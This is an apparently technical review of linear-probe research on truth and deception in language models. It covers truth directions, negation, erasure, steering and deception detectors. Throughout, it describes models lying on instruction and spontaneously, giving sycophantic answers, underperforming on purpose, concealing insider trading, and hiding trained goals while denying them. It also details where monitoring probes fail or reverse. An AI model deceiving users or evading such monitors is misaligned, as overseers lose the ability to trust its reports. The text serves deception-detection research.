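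Much of the 98% follows from the fact that the weighted cosine is a correlation, though Ying and colleagues leave a theoretical explanation to future work. The weighted cosine compares a probe from another domain with a probe trained on the test domain. The second probe is nearly perfect, so its scores almost reproduce the labels, and the first probe's correlation with those scores is close to its correlation with the labels. If true and false statements are d standard deviations apart on the transferred probe, its correlation with the labels is d/√(d² + 4) and, as before, its AUROC is Φ(d/√2). Correlations of 0, 0.45, 0.71 and 0.83 then correspond to AUROCs of 0.50, 0.76, 0.92 and 0.98, which is close to a straight line. So the weighted cosine mostly restates the transfer result. It also can't predict transfer to a domain without labels, because it needs a probe trained there.

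Estimating directions from few examples lowers cosines further. Armstrong and colleagues found cosines within 0.15 of zero in two small models and concluded that "language models allocate geometrically independent subspaces" to different notions of correctness. They computed each direction from 50 questions, and a rough calculation from their signal-to-noise ratios suggests that two separate sets of 50 science questions would give directions with a cosine of only about 0.4 in Llama-3.2-1B and 0.6 in Qwen-2.5-1.5B. If the other directions in Llama are equally noisy, dividing their measured cosines by 0.4 corrects for the noise, as is done for correlations between unreliable tests. A measured cosine of 0.15 then corresponds to a true one of about 0.4, so the directions would still differ but would be far from independent.

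### Negation as two directions

In 2024, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, in *Truth is Universal*, offered a geometric explanation of why probes trained on plain statements fail on negated ones. They proposed that a statement's truth affects activations along two directions. Let τ be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let p be +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The part of the activation that depends on truth is then

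τ t_G + τ p t_P

The general direction t_G separates true sentences from false ones whether or not they contain "not". The polarity-sensitive direction t_P also separates them, but true and false switch sides when the sentences contain "not". "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" have the same value of τp, so t_P in effect indicates whether the claim without the "not" is correct.

For affirmative statements, the expression becomes τ(t_G + t_P), and for negated ones it becomes τ(t_G − t_P). A difference-in-averages probe trained on affirmative statements therefore points along t_G + t_P. If t_G and t_P are at right angles and have lengths g and q, the cosine between the affirmative and negated truth directions is

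(t_G + t_P) · (t_G − t_P) / (|t_G + t_P| |t_G − t_P|) = (g² − q²) / (g² + q²)

The probe reverses on negated statements when q is larger than g. The table assumes that true and false affirmative statements are 3 standard deviations apart along the probe, and that noise is equal in every direction.

| Length of t_G | Length of t_P | Cosine between the two truth directions | AUROC of the affirmative probe on negated statements |
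|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 3 | −0.38 | 0.21 |

Training on equal numbers of both kinds cancels t_P and leaves t_G. Bürger and colleagues built a lie detector using both directions. It was 95% accurate in scenarios where a model had been led to lie, compared with 79% for ordinary logistic regression.

In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, Vicidomini (2026) measured a strong reversal in Qwen2.5-1.5B. An axis fitted to affirmative statements had an AUROC of 0.981 on other affirmative statements but 0.079 on negated ones, where t_G reached 0.954. The affirmative and negated truth directions had a cosine of −0.415, so by the formula t_P is about 1.6 times as long as t_G.

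In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) offer a way to count truth directions. Their method looks for directions that consistently separate the two versions of a sentence, and ranks them by eigenvalue. A single large eigenvalue suggests that the two versions differ in only one feature. They gave Llama-2-7B four versions of each statement about a city, with the right or wrong country and with or without "not". The top three directions separated the statements by truth, by whether the claim without "not" was correct, and by whether "not" was present.

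Three is also the highest count possible with this design, because the averages of four groups can differ along at most three directions. Only two of the three concern truth. Adding another contrast, such as past versus present tense, could raise the count even though the model stayed the same.

The direction with the largest eigenvalue may not track truth either. On COPA, a set of questions about plausible causes and effects, the top direction tracked whether an answer described something pleasant. It did little better than chance at identifying the right answer, while the second direction was 70% accurate.

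### The balance changes with layer, task and instructions

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, by Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, followed t_G and t_P through the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B. At layer 7, t_P explained about 38% of the truth-related variance and t_G about 10%. At layer 12, the layer Bürger and colleagues analysed, each explained about 33%. In later layers, t_G became dominant and t_P's share declined.

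If these shares are proportional to squared lengths, the formula gives a cosine of −0.58 between the affirmative and negated directions at layer 7, and zero at layer 12. Probe results are roughly consistent with this. Between layers 4 and 10, a probe trained on affirmative statements about cities separated true from false almost perfectly on other such statements but had an AUROC near 0 on negated ones. In the middle layers, it began to work on both. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional account describes a transitional stage in the model's processing, not a universal property of truth directions.

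The timing varies between models. Vicidomini measured the reversal at layer 14 of 28 in a much smaller model. A researcher who probes one fixed layer may therefore find one truth direction in a large model and two in a small one, even if both models represent truth the same way in later layers.

Poulis and colleagues also varied what the model had to do to check a statement. Truth became readable in early to middle layers when checking required only one or two facts about cities, but in much later layers for arithmetic and for claims such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. A probe trained on counting over two cities, which a model can do by checking each city separately, had an AUROC of only 0.57 on counting over five. A probe trained on the five-city lists reached 0.82, so the information was present, but the direction learned from two-city lists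 captured little of it.

On harder tasks, a probe may fail because the model does not compute the answer. Even probes trained on arithmetic with three operations separated true from false poorly, with an AUROC of 0.59 under one of the prompts. If the model never computes whether the equation is correct, the probe's failure is not evidence about how many truth directions the model has.

Instructions changed the directions too. Poulis and colleagues presented each statement either alone or after the question "Is the following correct?". For simple facts, the directions from the two conditions were almost at right angles in some layers. Directions from differently worded instructions were closely aligned, which suggests that being asked for a judgment matters more than the exact wording. The angles were measured with plain cosines, which could exaggerate how far apart the directions are. However,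 some probes trained without the question also lost much of their AUROC when it was added.

The instruction also helped probes transfer between some tasks. At layer 25, a probe trained on one-step arithmetic had an average AUROC of 0.96 on simple factual tasks when the statements appeared alone and 1.0 when an instruction came first. A model may compute a more general representation of correctness when the prompt asks it to judge correctness. If so, the number of truth directions depends partly on the prompt.

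### One axis against a full probe

Vicidomini, an independent researcher, asked how much of the truth signal a single axis captures in small models. The axis comes from pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet". Subtracting one sentence's activation from the other's removes most of what the two share, and the axis is the dominant direction among these differences. Vicidomini compared it with a logistic regression probe that could use all 1,536 dimensions of Qwen2.5-1.5B's activations.

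| Statements | Pairs | AUROC of the single axis | AUROC of the full probe | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common facts the model knows | 45 | 0.938 | 0.989 | 0.051 |
| CounterFact (many obscure facts) | 250 | 0.792 | 0.854 | 0.062 |
| CounterFact and TruthfulQA mixed | 250 | 0.638 | 0.841 | 0.203 |

Vicidomini concludes that truth has more dimensions when a model has less factual knowledge and when the facts are more varied. The evidence about knowledge is weak, because the first row has only 45 pairs, too few to distinguish gaps of 0.051 and 0.062. Vicidomini also reports that within each model family, the gap shrinks as the model gets more CounterFact answers right, but the published figures for 14 models don't consistently show this. For example, the smaller Granite model got 26% right and had a gap of 0.144, while the larger one got 34% right and had a gap of 0.150.

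Mixing the datasets had a much larger effect, which Vicidomini attributes to using one axis for statements whose truth directions differ. Part of the gap may come from TruthfulQA itself, where the axis separated true from false with an AUROC of only 0.656.

However, the full probe is also a single direction, because logistic regression computes one weighted sum. A gap between the axis and the probe shows that the direction along which true and false statements differ most isn't the best one for telling them apart, but it doesn't show that truth needs several dimensions. Schouten and Bloem distinguish between the direction an activation moves when a statement changes from false to true and the direction that best separates true statements from false ones. The two differ when some other feature overlaps with truth.

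For example, suppose truth always moves activations along (1, 0). In one dataset, sentence length varies along (1, 1), so the best probe is (1, −1), which is unaffected by length. In another dataset, length varies along (1, −1), and the best probe is (1, 1). The two probes are at right angles and would transfer poorly, although truth moves activations in the same direction in both datasets.

Vicidomini also found that the choice of last token can make truth look more one-dimensional than it is. If the sentence ends with a full stop, the activations for "star" and "planet" come from the same token, so any difference between them must have come from earlier in the sentence. Without the full stop, the last token is the answer word, and the average gap between the axis and the full probe across six models fell from 0.094 to 0.016. In one model, the gap disappeared. Vicidomini attributes this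 to the identity of the answer word, which both methods can use. Even before the first layer had processed the text, the AUROC averaged 0.534 without the full stop, compared with 0.500 with it.

### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

The broadest comparison of truth directions comes from Ying and colleagues, who covered five kinds of truth:

- definitional, such as a triangle having three sides
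- empirical, such as Paris being the capital of France
- logical, such as a = c following from a = b and b = c
- fictional, such as Peter Pan being able to fly
- ethical, such as whether an action is wrong

They added three deception tests from earlier work, on insider trading, deliberate underperformance and lying in a role, and built two new datasets. One contains the sycophantic switches from (A) to (D) described at the start. Each switch is paired with a conversation in which the same user prefers (A) and the model answers (A). The model agrees with the user in both, so a probe can't succeed just by detecting agreement.

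The prompts in the other dataset tell the model to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world. The user then expects false statements, so Ying and colleagues count a false statement as honest and a true one as a lie.

Probes trained and tested on the same dataset all had AUROCs above 0.95 in Llama-3.3-70B. Probes trained on any one of the five kinds of truth also worked well on the other four and on some of the deception tests, but their AUROCs were around 0.55 on sycophantic lies and on the dataset with inverted expectations. A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on each of them, which Ying and colleagues take as proof that general truth directions exist. As the example of five unrelated directions showed, joint training could produce this result even if the datasets shared no underlying direction.

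The probe trained on inverted expectations had an AUROC of about 0.28 on the five kinds of truth, which would be about 0.72 with its sign reversed. It had therefore learned something related to literal truth, but its labels had reversed the sign. With a different definition of a lie, the same direction would have looked like a moderately successful truth probe.

The failure on sycophancy also has two possible explanations. The model may represent sycophantic lies separately from other falsehoods, or the user's claim may have changed what the model represents as true, leaving no lie for a truth probe to detect. The high AUROC of the probe trained on sycophancy doesn't show which explanation is right, because that probe could be detecting a conflict between the user's answer and the one the model would otherwise have given.

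Ying and colleagues then compared chat models with their base models, which have been trained to predict text but not yet to act as assistants. Probes trained on definitional, empirical, logical and fictional statements detected sycophantic lies with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base versions of Llama-70B and Llama-8B, but 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. Two Qwen models showed the same drop in similarity between the directions, but only when a stronger penalty kept the probes' weights small.

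Ying and colleagues suggest that assistant training separates sycophancy from other falsehoods, and that this may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic. The results would look similar if assistant training made models more willing to believe their users. Researchers might be better able to distinguish these possibilities if they asked the model, in the same conversation, which answer is correct while giving it no reason to please the user.

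### Removing directions step by step

To look for general and specific directions in the same model, Ying and colleagues used iterative nullspace projection. It works as follows.

1. Train a probe and scale its direction v to length 1.
2. Remove that direction from every activation by replacing x with x − (v · x)v.
3. Train a new probe on what remains, and repeat.

In the earlier example with v = (0.6, 0.8), the activation (4, 3) scored 4.8, and removing the direction leaves (1.12, −0.84). The new activation scores zero, so the old probe is useless. Each new probe direction is perpendicular to all the earlier ones.

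Ying and colleagues first trained probes on all domains together and removed five directions in this way. The first direction alone was 85% to 100% accurate, depending on the domain. They then removed directions shared by smaller groups of domains and finally trained probes on single domains, which were still accurate on their own domain but mostly near chance on the others. They conclude that truth directions range from fully general to fully specific. The researchers chose when to stop removing directions, so the numbers of directions don't estimate how many the model has.

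Their other experiment used *LEACE* (2023), a method by Belrose and colleagues that removes a concept while changing the activations as little as possible. Belrose and colleagues proved that, for the kind of loss used to train probes, no linear probe can achieve a lower loss than a constant guess if and only if every class has the same average activation. LEACE makes the averages equal by rescaling the activations so that they vary equally in all directions, removing the direction that separates the averages, and undoing the rescaling.

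Suppose the variances are again 100 and 1, true statements average (3, 0.4), and false ones average (−3, −0.4). Dividing by the standard deviations, 10 and 1, turns these averages into (0.3, 0.4) and (−0.3, −0.4), which differ along the direction (0.6, 0.8). An activation at (20, 1) becomes (2, 1), and its score along that direction is 2. Subtracting 2 × (0.6, 0.8) leaves (0.8, −0.6), and undoing the rescaling gives (8, −0.6). The same steps move both the true and false averages to (0, 0).

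Ying and colleagues erased one of the five kinds of truth at a time and retrained all the probes. Probes for the erased kind fell to chance, while the others still worked almost perfectly on their own domains. The five kinds therefore can't all have exactly the same truth direction, but small differences between directions are enough to produce this result. If two truth directions have a cosine similarity of 0.95, removing one leaves 31% of the separation between true and false statements along the other. If the original separation is 10 standard deviations, about 3.1 remain, and the AUROC is still 0.99.

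The effect on transfer is more informative. After an erasure, the retrained probes still worked on some of the other domains but failed on others, as one would expect if groups of domains share directions. Ying and colleagues fitted a model that divides the activation space into parts used by different sets of domains, and it gave the most weight to parts shared by three to six domains. The fit penalises the total size of the parts, which favours sharing over separate directions for each domain, so the low weight on single-domain parts is only weak evidence against domain-specific directions. The low weight on a part shared by every domain is stronger evidence against a universal direction, because the penalty would have favoured such a part.

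### What happened when Ying and colleagues steered

To test whether these directions affect a model's answers, Ying and colleagues added them to the activations of Llama-3.1-8B. For each of 1,024 factual questions, they measured the change in log P(correct) − log P(wrong), where the wrong answer was of the same type as the correct one, such as another person's name.

Fourteen domain-specific directions raised this difference by 0.05 on average, while the general direction lowered it by 0.07. Both effects are small. If the two answers started out equally likely, the domain-specific directions would raise the correct one's share from 50% to 51.2%, and the general direction would lower it to 48.3%. Most of the effect came from questions on which the model already strongly favoured the correct answer, and there was almost none where it favoured the wrong one.

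Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction may be a combination of specific ones and that only the specific ones influence the output. But the test suited the specific directions, because many of them came from factual statements and all the questions were factual. The general direction also included sycophancy, and steering with the sycophancy direction alone did even more harm. The test measures how strongly a model favours correct answers, so it can't show whether the general direction affects the model's willingness to say what it believes.

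### Several traits or one trait recorded several times

A model with only one kind of truthfulness can still have several truth directions at right angles to each other. Suppose a model stores a single truth value as two numbers. Both average +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, with independent Gaussian noise that has a standard deviation of 1 in the first number and 2 in the second. The best linear probe relies more on the cleaner number, with weights (4, 1), and has an AUROC of 0.94. Removing that direction leaves (1, −4), which still separates true from false with an AUROC of 0.70, so iterative projection would count it as a second truth direction.

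LEACE would find one direction in the same data, because it removes at most one direction (measured after the rescaling) for any yes/no label, as He, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*. So the five general directions that Ying and colleagues extracted could be five noisy readings of a single judgment.

But one erasure is not always enough. In image-recognition models, He and colleagues erased one attribute from the activations for photographs of faces and could still detect it among photographs that shared the same value of a second attribute. The same mathematics applies to truth. Erasing truth from an even mixture of affirmative and negated statements removes t_G. Along t_P, the differences between true and false statements cancel across the mixture but remain within each group, so a probe trained only on affirmative statements would still work. Researchers should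 therefore repeat the test within each kind of statement after erasing truth from the whole collection.

Another way to count is to take the difference between the average activations for true and false statements in each domain, then factor-analyse the cosines between these differences. If six domains have pairwise cosines of 0.25, the first eigenvalue is 1 + 5 × 0.25 = 2.25 and the other five are 0.75, which suggests one weak shared direction and six specific ones. But six sufficiently noisy estimates of the same direction would also have pairwise cosines of about 0.25. Splitting each domain's statements in half and estimating a direction from each half distinguishes the two cases. If the two estimates within a domain also have a cosine of about 0.25, at the same sample size as the estimates compared across domains, there is no evidence that the domains differ. If they have a cosine of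 0.9, the domains have different directions.

Vicidomini provides some evidence that the differences between truth directions are real. The angles between truth axes for 33 categories of fact formed a similar pattern in all 14 models, with an average agreement of 0.80 after correction for noise. Random error would not produce the same pattern in separately trained models. The pattern could still come from subject matter, if facts about similar topics have similar truth directions, so it doesn't show that the models have 33 notions of truth.

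The clearest way to tell noisy copies of one judgment from separate features is to test them on cases where the two should give different results. Copies should make the same mistakes when the model is wrong. If the model treats "Sydney is the capital of Australia" as true, every copy should tend to score that statement as true. Separate features can differ systematically, as t_G and t_P do on negated statements. By this standard, t_P is not a second copy of t_G, but the five general directions remain untested. Researchers could score them on statements that a model consistently gets wrong and see whether all five repeat the model's errors.

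## Whether false statements and intent to deceive share a direction

Most of the truth probes described so far learned from sentences that were simply true or false. But a model can say something false without deceiving anyone, or mislead someone using only true statements. A probe that separates honest from deceptive responses may be detecting that a sentence is false, that the model believes it is false, or that the model means to mislead someone.

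An ordinary lie usually has all three properties, so it can't show which one a probe detects, but other cases can. The table shows how a perfect probe for each property would classify the cases.

| Case | Falsity probe | Belief probe | Intent probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lie: the model knows a drug failed its trial and says it worked | Flags | Flags | Flags |
| Honest mistake: the model says, and believes, that Sydney is Australia's capital | Flags | Passes | Passes |
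| Failed lie: the model believes humans have 24 pairs of chromosomes and says 23 to mislead | Passes | Flags | Flags |
| Misleading truth: the model says most patients improved, but not that more improved on a placebo | Passes | Passes | Flags |
| Fiction: the user asks for a story about dragons in Paris | Flags | Flags | Passes |

How to classify fiction is debatable. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) note in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that one could also say fictional text isn't false at all.

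On a test that contains only lies and sincere true statements, all three probes have an AUROC of 1. Suppose instead that a test has 100 deceptive responses (80 lies and 20 misleading truths) and 100 honest ones (80 true statements, 10 honest mistakes and 10 pieces of fiction). The intent probe still has an AUROC of 1, but the belief probe drops to 0.85 and the falsity probe to 0.80. A probe that does not detect intent can therefore have a fairly high AUROC on a mixed test, so researchers need to report results for each kind of case separately.

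Researchers rarely have the data to test whether false statements and intent to deceive share a direction. Shi and colleagues surveyed 50 benchmarks and found that all of them tested fabrication, while 18% tested omission. Only three addressed misleading truths, and none focused on them.

Intent is also hard to label. Smith and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a scenario from MASK in which it guards a secret facility and the president asks whether the documents are still secure after a possible breach. Gemini assured him that they were, but it also described its own rigid posture and steady voice. MASK would count this as a lie, although Gemini may have thought it was writing fiction. In another example, a user says that the correct answer to a multiple-choice question will help them build a bioweapon. Gemma 3 27B often chose a wrong answer and then told the user that it had done so on purpose.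 It seemed to believe the answer was false, but it was hardly trying to deceive the user.

There may not be a common mechanism for a probe to find. Smith and colleagues compare deception to a kind of attack that a chess program often plays without having any internal feature for it, because each move comes from a separate search. They don't think language models work exactly like this, but they expect simple, reflex-like kinds of deception to have separate mechanisms.

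### Probes trained on pairs of instructions

Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, tried to detect intent by keeping the sentence the same and changing the instruction before it. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, describe the method:

1. Take a factual statement, such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal".
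2. Insert it as the model's response to two different prompts. One tells the model to pretend to be an honest person making statements about the world, and the other tells it to pretend to be a dishonest one.
3. Record the activations for the statement, leaving out the last five tokens, so that the text breaks off before it is clearly true or false.
4. Fit a logistic regression that predicts which instruction the model received.

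Both classes contain the same statements, so the probe can't succeed by recognising false sentences. But the instructions differ in more than intent. One contains the word "dishonest", describes a different character and makes a false ending more likely, and the probe could have learned any of these differences.

The method worked well on deception very different from the training data. Natarajan and colleagues reported an AUROC above 0.96 on tests in which a model concealed insider trading or underperformed on purpose. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also reported that the probe caught 96% of the lies in a set of role-plays, with a cut-off meant to flag only 1% of ordinary responses. Cooney and colleagues found that the released code had set this cut-off using individual token scores pooled across all responses, rather than each response's average score. With the cut-off corrected, the probe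 caught 73.2% of the lies. The error doesn't affect the AUROC results.

The probe also raised false alarms. Parrack and colleagues later found that it often flagged fiction and role-play, which a good intent probe should not do. In an example from Natarajan and colleagues, Gemma 2 9B played a Boeing spokesperson told to protect the company's reputation. When an airline executive asked whether Boeing had known about software problems in the 737 MAX before the crashes, the model answered truthfully, but the probe flagged the answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may flag honest answers as deceptive when the role calls for a lie. A different probe, trained on instructions to state or contradict the facts, did not flag the same answer.

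### What changes when a model obeys an order to lie

Long, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, examined models that were about to give their own answers. They asked Llama-3.1-8B whether statements such as "The city of Tokyo is in Japan" were true or false. One prompt told it to be honest, one was neutral, and one called it a dishonest assistant that must answer incorrectly. On simple affirmative statements, its accuracy was 97% with the neutral prompt and 10% with the dishonest one. (Not every model obeyed. Mistral-7B remained 92% accurate.)

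Under all three prompts, a linear probe could predict whether Llama would answer "True" or "False", with the highest accuracy around layer 14 of 32. Long and colleagues suggest that the model retains the fact and switches its answer in later layers. That may be right, but they trained a separate probe for each prompt. If a model always lies under one prompt, its answer is always the opposite of the truth, so a probe trained on that prompt can predict the answer by detecting truth and reversing the sign.

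Testing the probe trained on the honest prompt on the dishonest prompt would show whether it detects truth or the model's planned answer. If the model lies about 90% of the statements, a perfect truth probe would classify every statement correctly but predict only 10% of the model's answers. A perfect probe for the planned answer would do the reverse.

Long and colleagues also used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite an activation as a combination of a few features chosen from many thousands. The honest and neutral prompts activated similar features. The dishonest prompt changed them much more, most sharply in layers 10 to 15 for statements about cities. But this prompt also contains the words "dishonest", "deceptive" and "incorrectly", which could activate different features. As a control, researchers could tell the model to swap "True" and "False" in a code that the user knows. The model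 would give the same answers as under the dishonest prompt without misleading anyone, so features that changed only under the dishonest prompt would be better candidates for representing deceptive intent.

### Two thousand probes and sixteen kinds of deception

If instruction pairs capture a general intention to deceive, their exact wording shouldn't matter much. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the instructions, factual statements, layer and tokens. They calculated how much of the variance in AUROC each choice explained, and repeated the analysis on Llama-3.3-70B.

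| Choice | Gemma 2 9B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction pair | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| Layer | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| Factual statements | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Tokens | 0.6% | 0.3% |

Natarajan and colleagues conclude that the probes detect intent rather than content. The small effect of the factual statements only weakly supports this, because the same statements appear in both classes and so can't be used to predict the label. We would also expect the large effect of the instructions if each probe had learned cues specific to the wording it was trained on.

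These percentages also depend on how much each factor varied. Suppose one instruction pair gives AUROCs of 0.80 and 0.76 at two layers, and another gives 0.62 and 0.58. The choice of instruction pair then explains 95% of the variance in AUROC. If the second pair had given 0.70 and 0.66, it would explain 86%, even though the difference between layers is the same. Natarajan and colleagues wrote 57 instruction pairs but compared only three layers on Gemma.

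Sixteen of the pairs each target one kind of deception, such as white lies, bluffing, concealment or forgery. Natarajan and colleagues tested the probes on ten datasets, five of them from MASK. The probe based on the original pair from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had a mean AUROC of 0.689. The best single probe, which they selected on separate examples, reached 0.721. Using whichever of the 16 probes worked best on each dataset raised the mean to 0.797.

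The largest gain was on MASK questions about known facts, where the AUROC rose from 0.374 to 0.697. The better probe came from a pair of instructions about giving a convenient answer instead of an accurate one. But reversing the original probe's sign would have raised the AUROC to 0.626, so most of the improvement came from correcting the sign.

Choosing the best of 16 probes after seeing their results also inflates the score. With about 200 examples, as in this dataset, the best of 16 independent and equally good probes would score about 0.07 too high by luck. In the smallest dataset, which has 54 examples, the inflation could be as much as 0.14. Many of the probes give similar scores, which reduces the inflation, but luck could still account for a good part of the average gain of 0.108.

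Natarajan and colleagues call the 0.797 a post-hoc ceiling and ran two tests to address this worry. First, they created a synthetic dataset for each of the 16 kinds of deception, so they knew in advance which probe should match. The instructions were worded differently from those used in training. The matching probe ranked in the top three on eight of the 16 datasets, compared with three expected by chance, and beat the original probe on 12. Second, on the real datasets, they picked the best probe using half the examples and tested it on the other half. It ranked first again 45% of the time, compared with 6% by chance.

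These checks show that some probes suit some datasets better, but the kind of deception may not be the reason, because the two halves of a dataset also share its quirks. In the synthetic data, the prompts again tell the model to deceive in a particular way, so a probe may recognise a similar instruction in different words. Natarajan and colleagues also acknowledge that many probes did well on evasion, hoaxes and forgery, which suggests that the probes partly detect something shared.

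The probes' scores also suggest a shared signal. Scores from six of the probes, including those for evasion, white lies and forgery, correlated at 0.85 on average. The evasion instruction was to deflect without outright lying, while the forgery instruction was to fabricate details, so these two probes probably aren't just detecting false sentences. The counterfeit probe, which came from instructions about inventing sources, did not group with any other probe.

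Even the best-matched probes did much worse than probes trained on part of each test dataset, which had an AUROC of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. But the probes trained on the test datasets could also use any difference in style between honest and deceptive answers, so the gap doesn't show how much information about deception the matched probes missed.

Cooney and colleagues found that more varied training data didn't reliably help. They retrained the original kind of probe on data from Natarajan and colleagues and tested it on lies with different motives. Median balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on lies and on honest answers, fell from 0.84 to 0.81. This doesn't test whether matching works, because the test mixed many kinds of lie.

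### Deception without an instruction

Deployed models usually have no instruction to deceive. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, September 2026) compared deception with and without such an instruction in Llama-3.1-70B. Every prompt described a scenario, stated a fact and asked about it. Some prompts included an instruction to be honest, to fabricate or to omit information. Others included only an incentive to deceive, and an AI judge labelled the responses.

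At layer 35, the directions for instructed and spontaneous fabrication had a cosine of 0.52, and the two directions for omission had a cosine of 0.44. Random directions would typically have a cosine of about 0.01. Each cosine compares one kind of deception across the two settings, so these results don't show how similar fabrication is to omission.

Probes trained on spontaneous deception transferred better than those trained on instructed deception.

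| Trained on | Tested on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Spontaneous | Spontaneous | 0.981 |
| Spontaneous | Instructed | 0.999 |
| Instructed | Spontaneous | 0.918 |

Luikham suggests that spontaneous deception leaves subtler traces, so a probe trained on it has to learn something more general. The noisier labels may also have stopped the probe from relying on features specific to one setting.

The difference was much larger for classifiers that also had to name the kind of deception. One trained on instructed examples recognised 99.5% of honest responses but identified only 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of spontaneous omissions. One trained on spontaneous examples identified 100% of instructed fabrications and 92% of instructed omissions. The instructed examples may therefore have taught the first classifier to distinguish the two instructions more than the two kinds of deception.

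Luikham also steered the model by adding or subtracting directions at layers 19 to 32. An AI judge scored how deceptive the responses were, from 0 to 100. The scores below are for prompts that gave only an incentive.

| | No steering | Subtracting the instructed direction | Adding the instructed direction | Subtracting the spontaneous direction | Adding the spontaneous direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
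| Fabrication | 6.2 | 1.3 | 84.8 | 3.6 | 45.9 |
| Omission | 49.7 | 17.4 | 75.5 | 14.0 | 87.8 |

The spontaneous directions also affected instructed deception, though they suppressed it less than the instructed directions did. When the model was told to fabricate, subtracting the spontaneous direction lowered the score from 92.8 to 37.8, while subtracting the instructed direction lowered it to 6.9.

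The model rarely fabricated without an instruction, so Luikham also analyzed the scenarios where it had separately. Subtracting the instructed direction made 97% of these responses honest, and subtracting the spontaneous direction made 86% honest, which is consistent with 28 and 25 out of 29 scenarios. Subtracting random directions made 35% honest, so some of the change came from disturbing the model.

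Successful steering doesn't prove that instructed and spontaneous deception have the same cause. The steering directions came from the last token of the prompt, where the instructed direction may largely represent having been told to deceive instead of to be honest. Adding it could act like an instruction to lie, and subtracting it like an instruction to be honest, which could change the model's behaviour even if its spontaneous deception had a different cause. Directions taken from that token steered the model best, but spontaneous deception was barely detectable there (AUROC 0.60).

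### When a probe ranks lies as more honest

Kretschmar and colleagues built *Liars' Bench* (2025) to test detectors on lies that differ in the model's reason for lying and in what it lies about. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) tested logistic regression probes on four of the benchmark's settings in Mistral Small 24B. They trained the probes on other examples of deception and read the activations at 20% and 66% of the model's depth. For comparison, they trained a separate probe on each setting, using activations from a follow-up question about whether the model had been deceptive.

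| How the model lies | Transferred probe, 20% depth | Transferred probe, 66% depth | Probe trained on the setting, 66% depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convinces the user of something false about itself | 0.76 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Denies knowing the user's gender | 0.40 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Chooses a wrong answer to avoid causing harm | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Denies having hazardous knowledge | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.95 |

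The most striking result came from denials of hazardous knowledge, where the transferred probes consistently ranked the lies as more honest than the truthful answers. The original benchmark had reported the same reversal in Llama-3.3-70B, with an AUROC of 0.12. Moustafa and colleagues conclude that the model represents this kind of lie and direct fabrication in opposite ways.

A simpler possibility is that the probe learned to associate caution with honesty. Here the lie is a cautious denial and the honest answer admits to dangerous knowledge, so such a probe would rate the lie as more honest, whatever the model intended. Comparing these lies with sincere denials from models that lack the knowledge would remove this cue.

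Bad labels may explain some of the other weak results. For the wrong-answer setting, Cooney and colleagues had another model check the answers marked as correct in the Llama-3.3-70B data. It disagreed in 34% of the cases labelled as lies and 13% of those labelled honest. If every disputed label were wrong, a perfect lie detector would have an AUROC of only about 0.77.

### Many kinds of deception or many sets of cues

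Poor transfer could mean that models represent different kinds of deception differently, or that probes learn irrelevant cues specific to their training sets. To distinguish these explanations, researchers could build several training sets for each kind of deception, using the same set of formats for every kind. If models represent the kinds differently, a probe trained on concealment in press statements should work better on concealment in chats than on fabrication in press statements. If the probe has instead learned cues from the format, it should work better on fabrication in press statements. This design follows Campbell and Fiske's multitrait-multimethod matrix, with kinds of deception as the traits and formats as the methods.

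No study described here runs the full comparison, but Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) provide evidence in *Telling FIBS* that narrow training data caused some of the earlier failures. They trained probes on 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources, labelled by whether the model states something it believes is false. The labels leave out intent and misleading truths, so these are belief probes. Most of the transcripts end with a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" and a true or false reply.

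The probes transferred to a kind of lie absent from their training data. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested them on eight models trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. Seven of the models came from Cooney and colleagues, whose simpler probes had done poorly on such denials. The AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.997 for five models, 0.81 and 0.83 for two others, and 0.63 for the last. In one comparison, two models denied having the same goal, but only one of them had it. The probe distinguished the true denials from the false ones with an AUROC of 0.995. Wording can't explain this result, because Hollinsworth and colleagues removed the models' reasoning and the remaining transcripts had the same structure.

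This success on new kinds of lies is stronger evidence of a shared signal than success after joint training would be. But it doesn't establish a single direction, because the probe in these tests was a small transformer that combined many layers and tokens. The follow-up question may also have prompted the model to make a general judgment about its own truthfulness. The model's probabilities of answering "Yes" or "No" to that question detected the hidden goals about as well as the probe did, with a median AUROC of 0.913 compared with 0.908 for the probe.

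One of the eight models promotes a fictional cloud provider to business customers but not to free users. When it denied this goal to business customers, the probe detected the lie with an AUROC of 0.997. When it gave the same denial to free users, the AUROC fell to 0.75, and a cut-off that caught 94% of the lies to business customers caught only 2% of the denials to free users. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model may not believe it has the goal when talking to free users. If so, the denial is an honest mistake and a belief probe should not flag it, but the result would look much the same if the probe had failed to detect a lie.

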